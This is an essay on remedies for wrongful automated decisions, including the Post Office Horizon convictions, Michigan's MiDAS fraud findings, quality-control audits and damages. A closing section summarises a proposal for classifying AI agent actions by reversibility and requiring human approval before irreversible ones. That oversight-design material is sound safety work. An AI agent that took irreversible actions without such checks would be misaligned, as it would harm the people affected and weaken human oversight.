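None of these conditions concerns whether a bug affected the branch's accounts, so the Act probably cleared some people who did steal. The government accepted this, but made applicants for compensation sign a statement that they had not committed the offence. The trade-off is easier to justify than in the Netherlands, because quashing a thief's conviction years after the sentence ended does the public little harm, whereas an innocent person with a criminal record continues to suffer from it.

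The Act excludes cases that the Court of Appeal had already considered, so someone who appealed early and lost keeps a conviction that Parliament would have quashed if they had never appealed. It also excludes prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions and cases involving Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that in June the Post Office was opposing appeals by people with Capture convictions, although an influential group had told it there was a "clear case" that those convictions were unsafe. These people still need evidence about software from the 1990s.

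For those whom the Act did cover, relief came as much as 24 years after their convictions, and some had already died.

### Reforming the presumption

The presumption still appears to be in force. The UK government sought views on it in January 2025 through a Ministry of Justice call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed that April. That government left office in 2026, and there seems to have been no formal response or bill.

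Ministers were considering a narrow reform. According to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, it would apply to evidence generated by software, including AI, but not to evidence that a device merely captures or records. A Horizon balance would presumably be covered, but a text message would not. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that the government worried trials could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device works.

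The worry is reasonable, but recording data is hard to separate from generating it. Horizon recorded the sales that staff entered at the counter and then calculated what should be in the till, and a fault in either step could create a shortfall. Storage can also fail. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a bug in its software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

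Restoring section 69 might achieve little, because a supplier's employee could sign a routine statement that the system was working. Requiring the prosecution to disclose known faults and the relevant transaction records would be more useful, since a defendant's expert could examine them. Computer Weekly reports that Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has long campaigned for reform, wants specialists to write and regularly update a code of practice for judges and lawyers. A code could set different requirements for a breathalyser and a national accounting system.

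### Each decision, or only the system?

In both scandals, people got relief without anyone reconstructing the decision against them, so a decision can be reversed without a reconstructable record of it. But somebody first needed evidence that the system was at fault. The subpostmasters used the error log and expert analysis of Horizon. In the Netherlands, journalists, lawyers and members of parliament relied on internal documents about how the authority treated suspected fraud.

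Statistics can raise suspicion without such documents. Based on Mayer Brown's figures, Post Office convictions rose from about 8 a year before 1999 to more than 50 a year afterwards. That rise should have prompted an investigation, but the Post Office could argue that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, so only evidence about the software could show whether it was faulty.

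How much evidence about a system can do for an individual depends on the kind of fault.

| Fault | What evidence about the system establishes | What a record of the decision adds |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong rule, such as Robodebt averaging or the Dutch all-or-nothing rule | That every decision under the rule was unlawful | How much each person should get back |
| A bug that affects some cases, such as those in Horizon | That any decision may be wrong | Which decisions were wrong |
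| An official's failure, such as not sending a letter | How often it happened, at best | Whether it happened to this person |

If the rule itself is wrong, a government can correct decisions in bulk with little risk of helping the wrong people, and it needs individual data mainly to calculate the amounts. If the fault is an occasional bug or a clerk's omission, the government has to choose between helping people who weren't wronged and refusing some who were. For example, evidence that version 3.2 sometimes counts payslips twice would give the benefit claimant a good reason to demand a review, but it wouldn't show that it did so in her case.

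Even evidence about a system often comes from records of individual cases. In 2013 the Post Office told outside investigators that two Horizon bugs had affected 76 branches. It could count them only because Fujitsu still had each branch's transaction data.

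## Accountability without reversal: compensation, penalties and prevention

The Dutch government could still repay families years later, and the British government could still clear convictions, but some decisions can't be undone. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant and the employer hires somebody else, a tribunal can't give the applicant that job without taking it from the other person. Reversal can also upset people who relied on the original decision in good faith, and where scores depend on one another, as in Houston, correcting one may lower another. An organisation can still pay compensation or a penalty, or prevent the next mistake. If these measures are enough for accountability, enforceable reversal isn't necessary.

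### Quality control instead of appeals

Few people appeal, so an appeal system leaves most mistakes uncorrected. The law professor Jerry Mashaw began arguing in the 1970s that agencies handling huge numbers of benefit claims therefore need quality control as well as hearings. His *How Much of What Quality?*, a comment on US disability benefits, noted that the agency's appeal judges heard relatively few cases and varied widely in how often they granted benefits. Federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the denials that reached them.

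Quality control starts with a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody has appealed. Staff decide each case again, count the mistakes and look for shared causes. Suppose an agency has £1 million and each review costs £500. It can pay for 2,000 reviews, and if 30% of them reveal a mistake, it corrects 600 decisions. If it instead spends the money on testing and finds a fault that would have wrongly stopped 5,000 payments next year, it prevents about eight times as many errors as the reviews would correct. But the testing does not help the 600 people who are already without money.

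Several legal scholars share Mashaw's concern. Simon observes in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration* that *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US case on welfare hearings, treated fairness as a matter of individuals seeking relief for themselves, separate from everyday administration. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that quality control can "partially replace" the adversarial procedures that automation has made ineffective. The argument is stronger for software, because one repair can correct every later case.

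*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises the common reliance on human overseers and favours institutional checks before an agency adopts a system. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proposes a US Office of Government Integrity to oversee government systems and expose misuse. It also warns that adding procedures can delay help to the people who need it.

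### When human review adds mistakes

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) objects to individual review even when it is affordable, arguing that human reviewers may introduce more errors than they remove. He cites studies in which probation officers made predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding a statistical tool. He also points to US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places.

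Whether review helps depends on how accurate the original decisions were. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of wrong refusals but overturn 15% of right ones.

| | Accurate system | Inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong before review | 1,000 | 8,500 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 800 | 6,800 |
| Right refusals overturned | 1,350 | 225 |
| Errors after review | 1,550 | 1,925 |

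The same reviewers increase the accurate system's errors by more than half and remove over three-quarters of the inaccurate system's errors. In general, review reduces errors only if reviewers overturn more wrong refusals than correct ones, which depends on the share of refusals that are wrong as well as on the reviewers' accuracy. Counting errors this way treats paying someone who doesn't qualify as just as bad as refusing someone who does, which many people would dispute.

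Huq considers a narrower right, limited to people who lost with scores close to the threshold. He rejects that too, because he expects wealth and education to determine who appeals, and doubts that reviewers can tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he applies this to the predicted exam grades that replaced cancelled tests in 2020. Wealthier families might win higher grades they didn't deserve, while poorer students kept grades that were too low.

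Huq's evidence on overrides is less relevant to cases like the benefit claimant's. A probation officer who overrides a risk score makes a competing prediction, whereas the claimant's reviewer only has to establish whether an employer paid her once or twice. Huq accepts that people may have information that exposes a flawed record. His concern about who appeals is more persuasive, but an agency could address it by automatically sending every refusal to an independent reviewer, as Medicare Advantage insurers must when they uphold their own denials.

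Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry performance standards. He would enforce this right through mandatory audits or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits. Auditors would check whether errors fall mainly on vulnerable groups and require designers to justify their choices by comparison with the best available technology.

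An analogy in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2023) supports this approach. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate but need not explain how it works. An agency could likewise defend its software by showing that it performs at least as well as the process it replaced.

### What is owed to the person

A low error rate does not compensate the people harmed by the remaining errors. Suppose a risk score is perfectly calibrated, so that 71 of every 100 people who score 0.71 are ineligible. An agency that stopped payments to all 100 would withhold money from 29 people who were entitled to it, and a calibration audit would find nothing wrong.

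The thermometer analogy has the same weakness. A company could accept that the thermometer works and still object that the inspector had read the temperature of someone else's refrigerator. The benefit claimant makes the same kind of objection about her payslips. Coglianese himself thinks people must still be able to speak to a human and have their predicament acknowledged.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to treating decisions about people as a problem of accuracy alone. They argue that automated systems rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and that this changes the nature of the decision. An audit can repeat that mistake if it counts only the errors its designers thought to define. But Solove and Matsumi also say that people often review algorithms' output badly, so their argument doesn't show that ordinary appeals work.

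Individual complaints also reveal faults that audits miss. If a program counts a payslip twice for one claimant in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of including nobody affected. An affected claimant can notice the error because she knows how often her employer paid her. An agency that closed its appeal route to pay for more audits would lose that information.

### How MiDAS found fraud

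Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals ruling published on FindLaw, explains that when the software flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software determined that they had committed fraud. That determination became final unless they protested within 30 days.

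According to *Technology and Public Law*, the state imposed a penalty of 400% plus interest, so someone accused of taking $1,000 would owe more than $5,000. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

The 93% error rate often cited for MiDAS comes from an early review of only some of its findings, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, August 2017) gives fuller figures.

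| | Decided by software alone | Also referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

These rates measure false fraud findings, not false debts. The agency said that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat. In other cases, it had assigned quarterly wages from an employer to weeks in which the person hadn't earned them, much as Robodebt's software did. The lower rate for investigators doesn't prove that they caught half of the software's mistakes, since the software may have sent them different kinds of cases.

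State law provided several levels of appeal, from the agency up to the courts, but appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling based on the claimants' allegations, most claimants learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed.

The agency's own review therefore reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. This is good evidence for Mashaw's view that a systematic check can help far more people than appeals do. But the review still worked by reversing individual decisions, so it needed the power to change outcomes even though it didn't need people to appeal. It also came only after lawsuits and pressure from politicians, in some cases more than three years after the original finding.

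### What the claimants recovered

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but refunds couldn't undo all that had followed the accusations. *Technology and Public Law* reports that 1,100 people had filed for bankruptcy. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes and were still failing credit checks years later.

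In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman. He protested in time, but it seized his tax refund in June 2015, before properly considering his protest. That September it accepted that he had been eligible all along, and it later returned everything it had taken. He sued, arguing that the state had still violated his right to due process by taking the money without proper notice or a hearing.

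In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is only a voluntary obligation. Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that courts may order the government to stop violating the constitution, but only the legislature can create a right to damages.

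The parties agreed to settle for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency originally estimated that the software's findings affected more than 40,000 people. An earlier ruling had excluded anyone whose money the state first seized before 9 March 2015, because they had sued too late. Only 8,205 people were eligible, and 3,206 of them filed claims.

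Those who filed claims did fairly well. After legal and other costs, about $8.8 million was available for their economic losses, or roughly $2,700 each. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to claimants who had suffered hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy. Their lawyers said everyone eligible would receive more than the state had seized from them.

Damages can compensate for harm that a reversal doesn't undo, but getting them may still require a reversal. Nakeya Brown drove from Florida to object that she would get nothing from the settlement. The state had taken her tax refund in April 2015, after the cut-off date, but an administrative judge had ruled that she had left her job voluntarily and so didn't qualify for benefits. She denied leaving voluntarily. The judge approving the settlement told her that he had no authority to change that ruling. Even if it was wrong, she couldn't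 get damages without first having it reversed.

Claimants who sued in federal court had less success. The trial judge refused to let them sue as a class, and in 2023 the appeals court held that the two remaining supervisors were immune because no clearly established law had forbidden what they did. The US Supreme Court had also all but ruled out federal claims for damages directly under the US Constitution a month before the Michigan ruling, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

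### Four substitutes for reversal

Michigan's case also shows how much depends on the decider's incentives.

| Substitute | Effect for the wronged person | Effect on the decider |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Money for losses that a refund doesn't cover, often years later | Strong if errors cost more than they bring in and the decider pays |
| Penalties | Usually none | Strong if they are large and likely |
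| Injunction against a system | Stops further harm, but may leave past decisions in place | Strong, because the decider has to change its practice |
| Prevention | None for people already harmed | Depends on who checks the tests and can block the system |

**Damages** matter most when the decision-maker profits from its mistakes. Michigan's revenue from fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS, according to Huq's essay in Psyche. An agency that refunds only the 7% who appeal can keep most of what it wrongly takes, so refunds alone barely deter it. Damages can change that, but the Michigan legislature set aside the $20 million for the settlement, which probably weakened the effect on the agency.

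FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* reports that the agency later agreed to pay another $55 million over how it collected overpayments. The dispute apparently arose from pandemic-era claims, before the 2022 ruling, so the settlement doesn't prove that damages fail to deter.

**Penalties** have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a company saves €2 million by skipping tests and regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed €20 million to make skipping them unprofitable on average. Uber's fine was far larger than that, but the drivers received none of it. Fining a public agency is less effective, because the money moves within government and claimants may suffer if the agency has less to spend.

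**Injunctions**, or court orders to stop or change a practice, can protect people who would never sue, and so can settlements. In 2017 Michigan's agency settled a separate federal case by agreeing not to use MiDAS's automated functions without human review, and to reverse certain findings and issue refunds. It had already stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, so the promise of human review mainly kept it from starting again. The required reversals helped people whose money it had already taken.

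Prevention would have been best for everyone MiDAS harmed. If 85% of its findings were false, checking ten at random before launch would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least five false ones. An agency that skipped such a basic check has no good excuse. But the check would have needed someone with the authority to stop the launch and no stake in the revenue. It would also probably have missed a fault as rare as the duplicated payslip.

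### Sorting actions by whether anyone can repair them

AI agents make prevention more urgent because they can take many actions before anyone reviews them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose that developers decide in advance whether the effects of each kind of action are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should require beforehand. The examples below use a hypothetical agent working for the benefit agency.

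| Effects | Example | A suitable check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing an address on file | An automatic check, keeping the old address |
| Compensable | Delaying a payment, which causes a bank charge | A check of the reason for the delay, and a budget for repaying charges |
| Pausable | Deducting a debt from each month's benefit | Notice, and an automatic halt if the claimant objects |
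| Irreversible | Telling an employer that the claimant is suspected of fraud | An independent reviewer hears from the claimant first |

Shi and DiFranzo would ask for a person's approval just before an action that matters, such as sending a payment or message, while it can still be stopped. They don't want approval at every step, since people who face constant requests tend to approve them without thinking. The approver should see exactly what will change and have evidence other than the agent's own summary.

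Developers seldom describe such safeguards in public. Among 63 papers and other documents on AI agents, Shi and DiFranzo found that 40 clearly described the agent's access to tools and 37 clearly described its logs or monitoring. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, two described a way to repair the effects, and one described a way for people to challenge them. One person did most of the coding and the sample wasn't representative, so these numbers don't measure how many companies have such safeguards without publishing them. The study also didn't test whether sorting actions in this way prevents harm.

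Sorting decisions by whether they can be reversed is also difficult. Shi and DiFranzo rightly say that developers should judge reversibility by an action's consequences, not by whether software can undo the command. An agency can restart a stopped benefit with one command, but a claimant with no savings may be evicted within weeks of losing it. The same decision may therefore belong in different categories for different people, and the agency may not know enough about them to tell which applies.

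### A hearing before the harm

Stronger checks beforehand can move enforceable reconsideration to a point before the decision takes effect, rather than replace it. *Goldberg v. Kelly* did this for welfare payments. If Michigan had been unable to seize anything until it resolved a timely protest, Bauserman would have kept his tax refund.

Review before a decision takes effect preserves enforceable reconsideration only if the person affected can start the review and the reviewer can block the decision. An audit or an official's approval doesn't meet that standard if the person never learns what is about to happen. It may still prevent many mistakes, but it replaces an enforceable right with the organisation's own judgment. Shi and DiFranzo avoid this by keeping a separate stage at which people affected by an action, including those who never used the agent, can challenge it.

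An agency can continue payments during a dispute if it accepts the cost, but some decisions can't wait for a hearing. If a bank pauses a suspicious transfer for a week-long hearing, an honest customer might miss a house purchase, but if it lets the transfer through, a fraud victim might lose their savings for good. The bank has to act first, risking the less harmful error, and hear the customer as soon as possible afterwards. If it wrongly paused the transfer and the house has gone to another buyer, reversal is no longer possible, and the customer can get at most an enforceable right to compensation.
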